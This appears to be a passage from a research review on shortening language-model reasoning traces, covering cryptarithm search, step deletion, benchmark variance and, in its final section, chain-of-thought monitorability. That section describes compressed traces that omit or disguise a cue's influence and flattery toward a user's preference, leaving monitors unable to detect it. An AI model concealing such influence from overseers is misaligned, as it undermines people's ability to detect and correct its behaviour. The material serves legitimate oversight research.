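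The exception was a code-breaking puzzle called a cryptarithm. Each puzzle gives a few equations in which symbols stand for digits. The solver has to find the digits, the meaning of each operator symbol, and whether the numbers are written backwards. Patel's search program solved 71% of these puzzles. The model solved between 1% and 7% with each of the eleven trace designs Patel used.

The model often drew wrong conclusions from correct arithmetic. Patel checked 7,566 lines from 100 of its answers. In the most common type of line that ruled out a candidate, the arithmetic was always correct, but the conclusion followed from it only 35% of the time. In one case, the model worked out that 6 × 4 ends in 4, which was the digit it was looking for, and then wrote that nothing matched. In the training traces, such conclusions were always true. The model had apparently learned to write them without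 learning to check whether they were true.

Trace rewriting may also teach a student model to claim that approaches fail when it hasn't tested them. For example, a compressor might reduce a failed attempt to "factoring doesn't work here", which leaves out the evidence for that conclusion.

Patel then gave the model half or all of the key that links symbols to digits. With no key, it solved 3% of the puzzles. Half the key raised this to 5%, and the full key to 57%, on a test of 42 puzzles. Patel concludes that the search caused the failure. But the full key also removes most of the puzzle, so the experiment doesn't rule out that some training text could teach the search.

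In another of Patel's tasks, the model had to infer a rule that turns one string of eight bits into another. The results suggest that the source of the search in the training traces matters. After training on handwritten traces that stated the rule without a real search for it, the model solved about 5% of the puzzles. Training on its own successful attempts raised its accuracy from 53% to 68% over two rounds, and the share of answers that ran out of tokens fell from 18.6% to 0.2%.

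### How far the two results agree

Gandhi and colleagues taught a model to search by showing it searches, and Patel could not. Three differences between the experiments could explain this:

- A Countdown record writes out the remaining numbers at every step, and a dead end is simply a final number that differs from the target. In a cryptarithm, ruling out a candidate can require evidence from several equations at once.
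- The Countdown searches fit within 4,096 tokens. A cryptarithm has up to 3.6 million ways to assign ten digits to ten symbols, and Patel's model had 7,680 tokens.
- Gandhi and colleagues trained every parameter on half a million records in one format. Patel used LoRA on a model that already had its own habits.

Patel's title claims more than the evidence supports, since a model did learn Countdown, a search whose results are easy to verify. Patel acknowledges that the study covers one benchmark with a single training run per setting. The study does show that some searches are very hard to teach through text. Three other models trained on the same cryptarithm traces also solved 4% or less.

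In both experiments, students trained on direct solutions, which leave out the search, did badly. One exception was the winning model in the competition that supplied Patel's puzzles. Its team had it memorise 4,205 patterns of repeated symbols, each with a list of candidate solutions, so the model only had to recall a list and check it in the trace. Removing the search from the trace can work if the student has already memorised what the search would find, but a developer can't prepare such a list for competition mathematics.

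### Deleting and reordering steps in long traces

Unlike both sets of puzzle records, mathematical reasoning traces come from a reasoning model, and other models can evidently learn from them. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, tested which features of such traces a student model needs. They took 4,618 correct traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, damaged them in various ways, and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version.

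A language model divided each trace into steps wherever the reasoning changed direction, for example to check something or start again, so the steps are longer than the single sentences that some pruning methods delete. Traces with missing or out-of-order steps were still followed by the complete worked solution.

| Training traces | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned model) | 84.8% | 47.6% | 16.7% |
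| Complete | 89.2% | 58.5% | 40.0% |
| A third of steps deleted | 88.2% | 57.7% | 23.3% |
| Two thirds of steps deleted | 84.2% | 48.1% | 26.7% |
| All steps deleted, solution kept | 79.2% | 45.4% | 13.3% |
| All steps in random order | 81.8% | 49.1% | 23.3% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other traces | 77.0% | 41.1% | 10.0% |
| Sentences with words like "wait" removed | 86.6% | 54.4% | 33.3% |
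| 70% of digits replaced at random | 85.6% | 54.8% | 30.0% |
| Wrong final answers | 88.6% | 56.1% | 30.0% |

The OlympiadBench column is the most informative because the benchmark is hard for this student and has far more problems than AIME. Deleting a third of the steps lowered the score by less than a point, but deleting two thirds removed almost all the benefit of training. A student trained only on the final solutions scored below the untuned model.

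Li, Cao and colleagues conclude that the structure of a reasoning trace matters but the content of its steps hardly does. Their results on structure are convincing. A model trained on shuffled traces still wrote long answers, but more than 92% of them opened with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider. The claim about content needs qualifying, because replacing every digit in the traces with a random one reduced accuracy on MATH-500 to 5.4%.

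The result for digits doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that token pruning does most of its harm by deleting numbers, because replacing a digit with a random one preserves the form of an equation that deleting it would break. This student was also much larger than most of those in the pruning experiments and could already do the arithmetic.

The last row suggests a way to keep hard problems in the training set. The usual filter removes problems that no sample solved correctly. If training on traces with wrong answers works nearly as well as training on correct ones, a developer could keep some of the incorrect traces for the hardest problems. This would be riskier with shortened traces, because the wrong answer makes up a larger share of the text.

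### Random deletion at larger scale

In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (April 2026), Li, Xi and colleagues deleted smaller amounts from many more traces. They had DeepSeek-R1-0528 and gpt-oss-120b solve the same set of about 500,000 difficult math problems, kept only the correct traces, and trained four student models on each model's traces. They split the traces into steps at line breaks, question marks and full stops. In a sample of 100 problems, this gave an average of 260 steps for DeepSeek-R1 and 113 for gpt-oss.

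They then deleted 10% of the steps at random and trained again. Models trained on the gpt-oss traces lost clearly more accuracy than models trained on the DeepSeek-R1 traces, which lost little and sometimes improved. They tested 20% and 30% deletion only on Qwen3-8B, and the contrast remained. When trained on DeepSeek-R1 traces with 20% of the steps deleted, Qwen3-8B scored a little over one point higher (5% in relative terms) on BeyondAIME, a harder set of competition problems.

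Even traces for hard problems contain removable text, and the amount depends on which model wrote them. A language model labelled a third of DeepSeek-R1's steps as proposals of a new idea, compared with 22.5% for gpt-oss. DeepSeek-R1 was also more likely to follow one proposal with another without working out the first. Deleting a random sentence from a run of proposals often removes an idea that led nowhere, whereas deleting one from a long derivation leaves a gap in the reasoning.

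Li, Xi and colleagues also removed whole traces from the DeepSeek-R1 set. In one version they left out the 20% with the largest share of steps containing words such as "perhaps" or "alternatively", and in another the longest 20%. The limit in the table is the maximum length of the student's output.

| Student and output limit | Training traces | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
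| Qwen3-8B, 32,000 tokens | All | 96.8% | 63.0% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, 32,000 tokens | Without the most branching | 97.0% | 64.7% | 55.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, 32,000 tokens | Without the longest | 96.0% | 61.0% | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 32,000 tokens | All | 95.0% | 52.1% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 32,000 tokens | Without the most branching | 94.6% | 55.5% | 47.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 32,000 tokens | Without the longest | 93.6% | 44.7% | 38.0% |
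| Qwen2.5-7B, 96,000 tokens | All | 93.6% | 61.7% | 53.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 96,000 tokens | Without the most branching | 95.8% | 65.0% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 96,000 tokens | Without the longest | 94.0% | 51.5% | 41.9% |

Leaving out the longest traces changed MATH-500 scores by at most 1.4 points but lowered AIME scores by 2 to 11.5 points. The longest traces probably belong to the hardest problems, so this experiment shows how a student model's scores change when a length limit or filter removes those problems from its training set.

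Removing the traces that branched most raised every AIME score. Some searching is therefore harmful to train on, at least when the model drops its ideas without pursuing them. Overall length doesn't reliably identify these traces, and the two filters removed largely different ones.

### How much an AIME score can vary

Most evidence about shortened training on hard problems comes from AIME, where each exam has 30 problems. If a student solves a share $p$ of $n$ problems in one run, the standard error of its score is about

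$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At $p = 0.5$ and $n = 30$, the standard error of a score is 9 points. If the errors before and after shortening are independent, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of 13 points. The student would have to solve about eight fewer of the 30 problems before the drop exceeded two standard errors. In Li, Cao and colleagues' experiment, the student solved five fewer AIME problems after a third of the steps were deleted, but its OlympiadBench score fell by less than a point, so the AIME drop may well be due to chance.

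Repeated attempts remove only part of this uncertainty. Suppose a student always solves ten of the problems, never solves another ten, and solves the rest half the time. Luck in the attempts contributes an error of 5.3 points with one attempt per problem, 1.9 with eight, and 0.9 with 32. The choice of problems for that year's exam contributes a separate error of 7.5 points, which more attempts don't reduce. Comparing two students on the same exam cancels much of this second error, but shortening may happen to hurt the kinds of problem in that year's exam.

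Li, Xi and colleagues averaged 32 attempts at each AIME problem. They report margins of ±0.03%, which would be impossibly precise. The figures match a 95% interval of about ±3 percentage points, written as a proportion (0.03) with a percent sign added.

### AIME and GPQA results after shortening

The next table shows results for five approaches on AIME and GPQA Diamond, with MATH-500 for comparison. The "before" score comes from the same student trained on raw traces for CTS and TokenSkip, and from the untuned model for the others. The table includes *CRISP* for comparison, although its student does not train on shortened text.

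| Method and student | MATH-500 | AIME | GPQA Diamond | AIME attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTS at 0.87, Qwen2.5-14B | 90.2% → 91.6% | 2024: 40.0% → 50.0% | 51.5% → 60.6% | 1 |
| CTS at 0.58, Qwen2.5-14B | 90.2% → 75.6% | 2024: 40.0% → 10.0% | 51.5% → 46.5% | 1 |
| TokenSkip at 0.50, Qwen2.5-14B | 90.2% → 47.8% | 2024: 40.0% → 3.3% | 51.5% → 31.8% | 1 |
| ConPress, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 91.6% → 92.4% | 2025: 37.9% → 37.5% | – | 8 |
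| *CRISP*, uniform instruction, Qwen3-8B | 95.7% → 95.7% | 2024: 76.2% → 72.9%; 2025: 70.4% → 58.8% | 61.5% → 58.5% | 8 |
| *CRISP*, uniform instruction, Qwen3-14B | 93.0% → 96.3% | 2024: 75.0% → 73.8%; 2025: 69.2% → 62.9% | 62.2% → 61.9% | 8 |
| Zeng and colleagues' filter on Phi traces, Qwen3-8B | 89.2% → 60.2% | 2025: 33.3% → 13.3% | – | 1 |

(Where the table gives one attempt, every score corresponds to a whole number of problems out of 30, which suggests a single run.)

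Heavy shortening lowers AIME scores more than MATH-500 scores, as the CTS results suggested. Zeng and colleagues' student lost 33% of its MATH-500 score and 60% of its AIME score. The losses in *CRISP* were smaller, with none on MATH-500 and a clear one on the 2025 AIME. With mild shortening, the differences are mostly too small for these tests to detect.

GPQA scores seem to hold up better, partly because guessing among four options earns 25%. If a student guesses whenever it cannot solve a question, the share it can really solve is

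$$s = \frac{\text{score} - 0.25}{0.75}$$

By this estimate, the share of questions the student can solve falls from 35% to 29% for CTS at 0.58, and from 35% to 9% for TokenSkip. That is a drop of about three quarters for TokenSkip, although its raw score fell by less than two fifths. The estimate is rough because a student stuck in a loop may give no answer. GPQA also depends more on knowledge than AIME does, and a long search can't supply a fact the student doesn't know.

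### Can a student adapt its length?

Munkhbat and colleagues expect student models to write briefly on easy problems and at length on hard ones. This fits the results of ConPress and CRISP, whose students shortened their outputs less on AIME than on MATH-500.

Even a smaller cut in reasoning length can be too large, as it was for *CRISP*'s Qwen3-8B on the 2025 AIME. A smaller cut on AIME also may not mean that the student model detects difficulty. The problems may be unlike those it was trained on, so it reverts to its earlier, longer reasoning.

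Li, Cao and colleagues measured the output length of student models trained on either QwQ's long traces or short worked solutions from NuminaMath, a public collection. Each cell gives the average number of output tokens, with accuracy in brackets.

| Benchmark | Untuned | Trained on short solutions | Trained on long traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 684 (84.8%) | 515 (70.4%) | 3,972 (89.2%) |
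| OlympiadBench | 1,275 (47.6%) | 948 (36.4%) | 8,616 (58.5%) |
| AIME 2024 | 825 (16.7%) | 687 (13.3%) | 15,902 (40.0%) |

The model fine-tuned on long traces wrote four times as much on AIME as on MATH-500. The model fine-tuned on short solutions wrote only a third more on AIME than on MATH-500, and less on AIME than on OlympiadBench. A model apparently learns to write longer answers to harder problems from examples of long searches, which short solutions don't contain. The short solutions came from NuminaMath and were not shortened versions of the long traces, so their different authorship may explain some of the lost accuracy.

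One short solution in the paper's appendix shows how this can go wrong. The question is how many integers $n$ make

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(n^2) - (\log n)^2}{\log n - 3}}$$

a real number, with logarithms to base 10. The solution assumes that the denominator is positive, which requires $n > 1000$. It then finds that the numerator requires $n \le 100$. It notes the contradiction, drops the first condition, and answers 100. The right response is to go back and try a negative denominator, which leads to the correct answer, 901. A student that has only trained on solutions that run straight to the end has no example of that move.

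Adapting the length of reasoning to difficulty also requires estimating how hard a problem is before solving it. When Wu and colleagues set the length of each rewritten trace by difficulty, the compressor had the whole raw trace to work from, but the student has only the question. In Countdown, every puzzle has a three-line solution, and the question gives little sign of how long the search for it will take.

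ConCISE's early stopping also adapts to the problem, because it ends a trace only after an answer has appeared. Qiao and colleagues found that the model's measured confidence stays close to zero until the first answer, so the rule does not interrupt the search. But it removes little from traces on hard problems, because most of the trace comes before the first answer, as Deng and colleagues found. ConCISE's other mechanism does shorten the search, but it discourages checks regardless of whether the last step was right.

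### What a fair test needs

A fair test would compare students trained on raw traces with students trained on shortened ones, using traces from the same teacher for the same problems. It would report accuracy and length at each level of difficulty, because an average hides the pattern in the table of AIME results. The best measure of a problem's difficulty is how often the student solves it before fine-tuning.

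Each problem needs many attempts. Even 32 attempts at each problem on one AIME exam leave a 95% interval of about ±4 points on the difference between two students, if their errors are independent. Combining several competitions would narrow the interval and make the result depend less on a single year's problems.

Evaluations also need a generous output limit. In Li, Xi and colleagues' experiment, Qwen2.5-7B trained on all the traces scored 44.8% on the 2025 AIME with a limit of 32,000 tokens and 53.4% with a limit of 96,000. Raising the limit also increased the measured loss from leaving out the longest traces, from 6.8 points to 11.5. The lower limit had understated this loss because it cut off the model trained on all the traces more often than the one trained without the longest.

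Shorter answers use fewer tokens, however, so a developer could use the saved tokens for more attempts. On AIME, the CTS student at a ratio of 0.58 wrote about a seventh as many tokens as the student trained on raw traces, so it could make about seven attempts with the same number of tokens. If each had an independent 10% chance of success, at least one would be right 52% of the time. In practice, the attempts would tend to fail on the same problems, and the developer would still need a way to recognise the right answer. Comparing the students' accuracy at equal token counts would show whether training on the shortened traces is worthwhile.

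The training problems should be as hard as the test problems. Otherwise, a drop in accuracy could mean either that shortening fails on hard problems or that the student was never trained on any. To keep hard problems in the training set, developers should draw extra samples for problems the teacher seldom solves and avoid length limits that remove the longest traces. They should also report how many problems remain after each filter at each level of difficulty.

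## Whether shortened reasoning can still be read and monitored

A person or another model can read a reasoning trace for signs of trouble, such as a plan to cheat on a test or an answer chosen to please the user. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) point out in *Monitorability Is Trainable* that training shapes the trace to help produce a good answer, while a monitor uses it to predict what the model will do. The monitor may therefore need text that contributes nothing to the answer.

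Suppose a user mentions that they favour option C, and the model writes "The user seems to want C, so I'll go with C." A method that keeps only the steps leading to the answer may well delete this sentence, because the model could answer C without writing it. A monitor looking for flattery would then lose the evidence it needs.

### Legible, faithful and monitorable

A trace is legible if a reader can follow it, faithful if it reflects what produced the answer, and monitorable if a reader can use it to detect a given behavior. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) separates the last two in much the same way. A clear justification written after the model has settled on an answer is legible but unfaithful. A faithful trace about an obscure software bug may be useless to a monitor that can't judge the argument.

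Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, argue that evidence of faithfulness does not establish monitorability, or vice versa. In their first case study, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model looked for security flaws in code. The researchers removed a direction in the model's internal activations associated with identifying a flaw. This changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed random directions, so the reasoning step probably had some influence on the answer. Yet a jury of three language models was poor at judging whether the analyses were correct, even with the code, the trace and a reference answer. The jury matched the human verdict 42% of the time, less than the 53% it would have scored by calling every analysis correct.

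In the second case study, models answered factual questions that came with a hint attributed to an authority. A monitor correctly separated answers that the hint had changed from those it had not, but seven analyses of the models' internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. The study did not verify that the traces were faithful.

Neither case is conclusive. The effect on verdicts in the first was borderline (p = 0.051), and in the second a rule based only on the final answer did as well as the monitor. However, the argument does not depend on these cases. Faithfulness concerns the link between the computation and the trace, while monitorability concerns the link between the trace and its reader, so testing one does not test the other.

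Li, Ma and colleagues also treat a summarised or compressed trace as a different kind of evidence from a raw one, because it may lack the hedging and self-correction that a monitor needs to judge confidence. A company that shows users summaries can still keep the raw traces for its own monitors, but a model trained on shortened traces never writes the longer version.

### Three ways of rewarding brevity

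Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, measured both properties before and after training three models to write less. The models were Qwen3-4B-Thinking, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B-Think, and the training data consisted of about 2,200 competition mathematics problems. They compared three methods:

- ThinkPrune stops each trace at 3,000 or 4,000 tokens during training and rewards correct answers. Traces that already fit within the limit face no further pressure.
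- L1 puts a target length in the prompt and lowers the reward as the output departs from it in either direction. The researchers tested targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens.
- The group length penalty (GLP) samples several answers to one problem and gives the shorter correct ones a higher reward. Wrong answers gain nothing from being short.

All three methods use reinforcement learning rather than supervised fine-tuning on shortened traces, although the paper uses the word "fine-tune" for all of them.

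### What happened to faithfulness

Nobody can observe directly whether a trace matches the model's computation, so Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured whether it helps an observer predict the model's behavior. The observer, another language model, sees a question and the model's answer, then predicts the model's answer to a similar question. It does this once without the trace and once with it. If its accuracy is $a_{\text{without}}$ and $a_{\text{with}}$, the normalised simulatability gain is

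$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}}}{1 - a_{\text{without}}}$$

For the untuned Qwen3-8B, the observers' accuracy rose from 68.3% to 77.8% when they were given the trace. They gained 9.5 of a possible 31.7 points, which is an NSG of 30%. Most of the questions asked for a prediction about a person, such as whether a patient has diabetes.

The next table gives the NSG for each model. The figure in brackets is consistency, the share of ten repeated answers that match the model's most common answer.

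| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Olmo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8% (90.9%) | 32.7% (89.1%) | 38.4% (91.9%) |
| ThinkPrune | 29.6% (91.3%) | 29.0% (87.9%) | 38.5% (91.5%) |
| GLP | 33.1% (90.9%) | 23.0% (84.9%) | 29.7% (88.8%) |
| L1, 512 tokens | 30.6% (89.4%) | 24.6% (88.0%) | 21.5% (84.7%) |
| L1, 1,000 tokens | 26.4% (89.3%) | 24.3% (87.1%) | 21.3% (84.4%) |
| L1, 3,000 tokens | 25.3% (87.8%) | 26.4% (86.2%) | 20.3% (83.2%) |

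Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings. Two of the exceptions were on Qwen3-8B, where ThinkPrune shortened traces by 42% and GLP by 65% without a significant loss of faithfulness. Both methods lowered faithfulness on Qwen3-4B, so a developer can't assume that either will preserve it.

Length explains little of this pattern. On Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B, L1 did worst with its longest length target. Across the 15 settings, the change in NSG correlated more strongly with the change in consistency (0.87) than with the change in length (0.46). An observer can't reliably predict a model that gives different answers to the same question, however informative its trace is, so lower consistency limits how well any observer can do. Lewis-Lim and colleagues estimate that this effect accounts for more than half of the loss in 8 of the 11 settings.

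On the diabetes task, for example, the untuned Olmo3-7B answered yes for every patient with diabetic glucose levels and no for 99% of the others, and its traces named glucose as the deciding factor. After L1 training with the 1,000-token target, it answered yes for about half of the prediabetic patients and a quarter of those with normal glucose. Its traces still presented prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor, but its answers no longer tracked glucose closely. NSG on this task fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

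Whether this is a loss of faithfulness is debatable, because each trace might accurately describe how the model reached that answer but give little help in predicting the next one. For someone who reads traces to learn what a model will do, the practical effect is the same as if the traces were unfaithful.

L1 also damaged the models in other ways. Olmo3-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 92% to between 67% and 71%, and with the 3,000-token target the model wrote only 1,422 tokens on average. Under ThinkPrune and GLP, every model either improved or stayed within two points of its original score. Those six settings are the ones a developer might use, and faithfulness fell in three of them.

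### What happened to monitorability

Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured monitorability by adding a misleading cue to the prompt and testing whether a monitor, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, could detect from the trace that the cue had influenced the answer. One set of cues revealed the user's opinions, to test for flattery. The other set consisted of sentences added to medical exam questions, such as a claim that most colleagues favour a particular wrong option.

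Scoring the monitor is difficult because the model sometimes gives the cued answer without being influenced by the cue. Let $p_1$ and $p_0$ be the probabilities of the cued answer with and without the cue. At least a share $R$ of the cued answers must then be due to the cue, and the score is

$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}, \qquad g\text{-mean}^2 = \min\left(1, \frac{f}{R}\right)\sqrt{t_0\, t_1}$$

where $f$ is the share of cued answers that the monitor flags when the cue is present. The other two terms penalise false alarms. They are the shares of traces that the monitor correctly leaves unflagged when there is no cue ($t_0$) and when the model sees the cue but answers differently ($t_1$). Suppose the cue raises the probability of the cued answer from 0.2 to 0.5, so that $R = 0.6$. A monitor that flags 45% of the cued answers, with $t_0 = 0.95$ and $t_1 = 0.9$, scores 0.69.

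With the flattery cues, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below its untuned version, even with traces up to 70% shorter. The shortest traces still began by summarising the user's profile and relating it to the answer. With the medical cues, most models' scores fell by 0.1 or less, but L1 with the 512-token target lowered the scores of all three models by more than 0.2. Qwen3-4B's score, for example, fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

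In some of these failures, the trace no longer mentioned the cue. The monitor classified 40% of Qwen3-8B's responses with the cued answer as ignoring the cue, up from 6% before training. In others, the trace mentioned the cue but presented it as confirming a clinical argument. These cases rose from 11% to 37% for Qwen3-4B. The scoring counts them as undetected, although a suspicious reader might still notice the cue.

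Lewis-Lim and colleagues conclude that monitorability depends on how much shorter the traces are than the untuned model's, with a correlation of 0.68. But the clear losses in monitorability all come from the 512-token target, which also cut accuracy on MATH-500 to below 70%. On MMLU-Redux, a general knowledge test, Olmo3-7B's traces were 25% of their original length with this target and 19% with GLP, which apparently harmed monitorability much less. So general damage to the model could explain part of the loss, though the trace lengths may differ on the medical questions.

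The test was also easier than real monitoring, because the monitor was given the cue in its prompt and asked whether the cue had mattered. A real monitor usually isn't told what to look for. The tests didn't cover models that carry out long tasks on their own, where oversight matters most, because the available benchmark was too hard for models of this size.

### Whether this applies to fine-tuning

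The results show that a model trained with reinforcement learning can learn to write much less without hiding what influenced it. They do not show this for supervised fine-tuning on shortened traces, where a scoring rule or a compressor, rather than the model itself, usually decides which words to drop. The fine-tuning methods closest to the reinforcement learning setup are probably GLP and shortest-correct selection, since both favour short correct samples that the model wrote itself.

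*Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) provides evidence only for the extreme case of fine-tuning on examples with no traces (a retained ratio of zero). Ordinary fine-tuning on such examples quickly made reasoning models stop writing complete traces, leaving a monitor little or nothing to read. Final-answer accuracy mostly did not reveal this. Changing which tokens counted towards the loss preserved much of the reasoning.

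Monitoring may also matter more after shortening. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* reports that compression often weakened safety, resistance to hallucination and performance across languages. All three describe the model's behavior, so they could get worse even if its traces stayed readable.

### Restoring a pruned trace

Xia and colleagues, who developed TokenSkip, claim that deleting tokens does not make traces harder to interpret, because a language model can restore the full text whenever a user wants it. Their evidence is one easy problem about a person's age. Given a pruned trace with fragments such as "26 - 5 21", both Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-4o produced complete, correct solutions.

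The two solutions differ, however. GPT-4o wrote four numbered steps much like the original trace. Llama introduced the equations M = D − 5, M = L / 2 and L = 2M, none of which appear in the original. The prompt also included the question, which Llama could probably have solved without the trace, since it solves most GSM8K problems. So we can't tell from this example how much of the restored text came from the pruned trace. A better test would be to prune a trace that contains a mistake and check whether the mistake survives restoration.

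Even a perfect score on that test would apply only to traces that were first written in full and then shortened. A student trained on pruned traces writes the short version directly, so there is no original to recover. The restored trace is a second model's guess at what the student would have written in full.

This matters most when a monitor has to judge whether a cue decided the answer, as Lewis-Lim and colleagues' monitor did. Suppose a student's trace on a medical question ends "colleagues C. answer C." This could mean "My colleagues say C, so I'll answer C" or "My colleagues also say C, which agrees with my answer." In the first reading, the student says it followed the cue, while in the second it claims to have reached the answer independently. Xia and colleagues observe that connectives such as "so" and "since" generally matter less to the answer, so their method tends to delete the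 words that separate the two readings. A model asked to restore the trace would have to pick one, and its output would look equally fluent either way.

### How readable pruned traces are

Singh and Hakkani-Tür tested readability on a larger scale. They used greedy deletion to prune GSM8K traces written by Llama-3.1-8B, then had an unnamed language model rate 1,000 traces at each of three retained ratios. The table shows the share that received the best rating on each question.

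| Best rating | Ratio 0.9 | Ratio 0.8 | Ratio 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text fully readable, with no surface damage | 22.7% | 5.1% | 3.9% |
| Step structure intact | 92.2% | 78.8% | 57.3% |
| Reasoning coherent, with no gaps | 92.2% | 76.1% | 62.0% |
| Key quantities and equations preserved | 99.6% | 97.3% | 94.5% |
| Usable for training without cleanup | 94.1% | 85.9% | 67.1% |

Nearly all the other ratings were in the middle category. At a ratio of 0.7, the judge rated the structure as broken in only 0.4% of traces and never rated the text or the logic as severely damaged. Most of the damage was missing punctuation and small words, and the researchers saw the same when they checked 50 traces by hand. A reader can therefore still follow short arithmetic solutions, with a little effort, after up to 30% of the tokens are removed.

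The ratings are probably generous, because the judge saw the question and the original trace next to the pruned one. It could fill any gap from the original, which a monitor wouldn't have. Singh and Hakkani-Tür also rated only traces with correct answers and tested no ratio below 0.7, whereas trace rewriting often goes below 0.2. They acknowledge that they did not find the point at which a trace becomes unsuitable for human readers.

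They applied the same procedure to the students' own outputs and reported no invalid or inconsistent reasoning at a ratio of 0.7. The students were weak models that must have got many problems wrong, so the procedure probably detects clumsy writing better than bad reasoning.

Testing whether a reader can use the trace avoids some of these problems. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) gives weaker models increasingly long openings of a trace and measures how often they reach the right answer. If a weak model can reach the right answer from the original trace but not from the pruned one, the deleted text was helping it follow the argument.

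### Less filler and fewer clues

Shorter traces take less time and money to monitor. A person reading 250 words a minute needs about half an hour to read a trace of 10,000 tokens, and may miss one revealing sentence among dozens of repeated checks. A trace of 200 tokens takes less than a minute. Automated monitors also cost less to run on shorter text, so a developer could check more answers or use a better monitor.

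Shortening a trace may remove reasoning that a monitor needs. Anwar and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120B using reinforcement learning with a length penalty. A language model then gave its traces a combined score from 0 to 4 for legibility and coverage, meaning whether the trace contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. The score fell from 3.79 to 3.48 on GPQA Diamond over 200 training steps, but only from 3.96 to 3.87 on MMLU-Pro.

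Further training to make the traces more informative about the model's outputs reversed some of this loss. On GPQA Diamond, it recovered 56% of the lost score and used up only 20% of the tokens saved by shortening. On AIME, it recovered 24% of the lost score and used up 28% of the saved tokens. Evidently, some of the text that length training removes is useful enough to a reader to justify its length.

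Developers can influence this choice directly when fine-tuning, because they can inspect the training text. They could instruct the compressor to keep any mention of a user's wishes, a hint or an outside opinion, along with the words that connect it to the answer. Mathematics problems contain few such mentions, so the training set would need other kinds of questions. The usual filter would also have to change, because it discards every trace in which a misleading cue led to a wrong answer, and those are the traces in which a model might state that it followed the cue.
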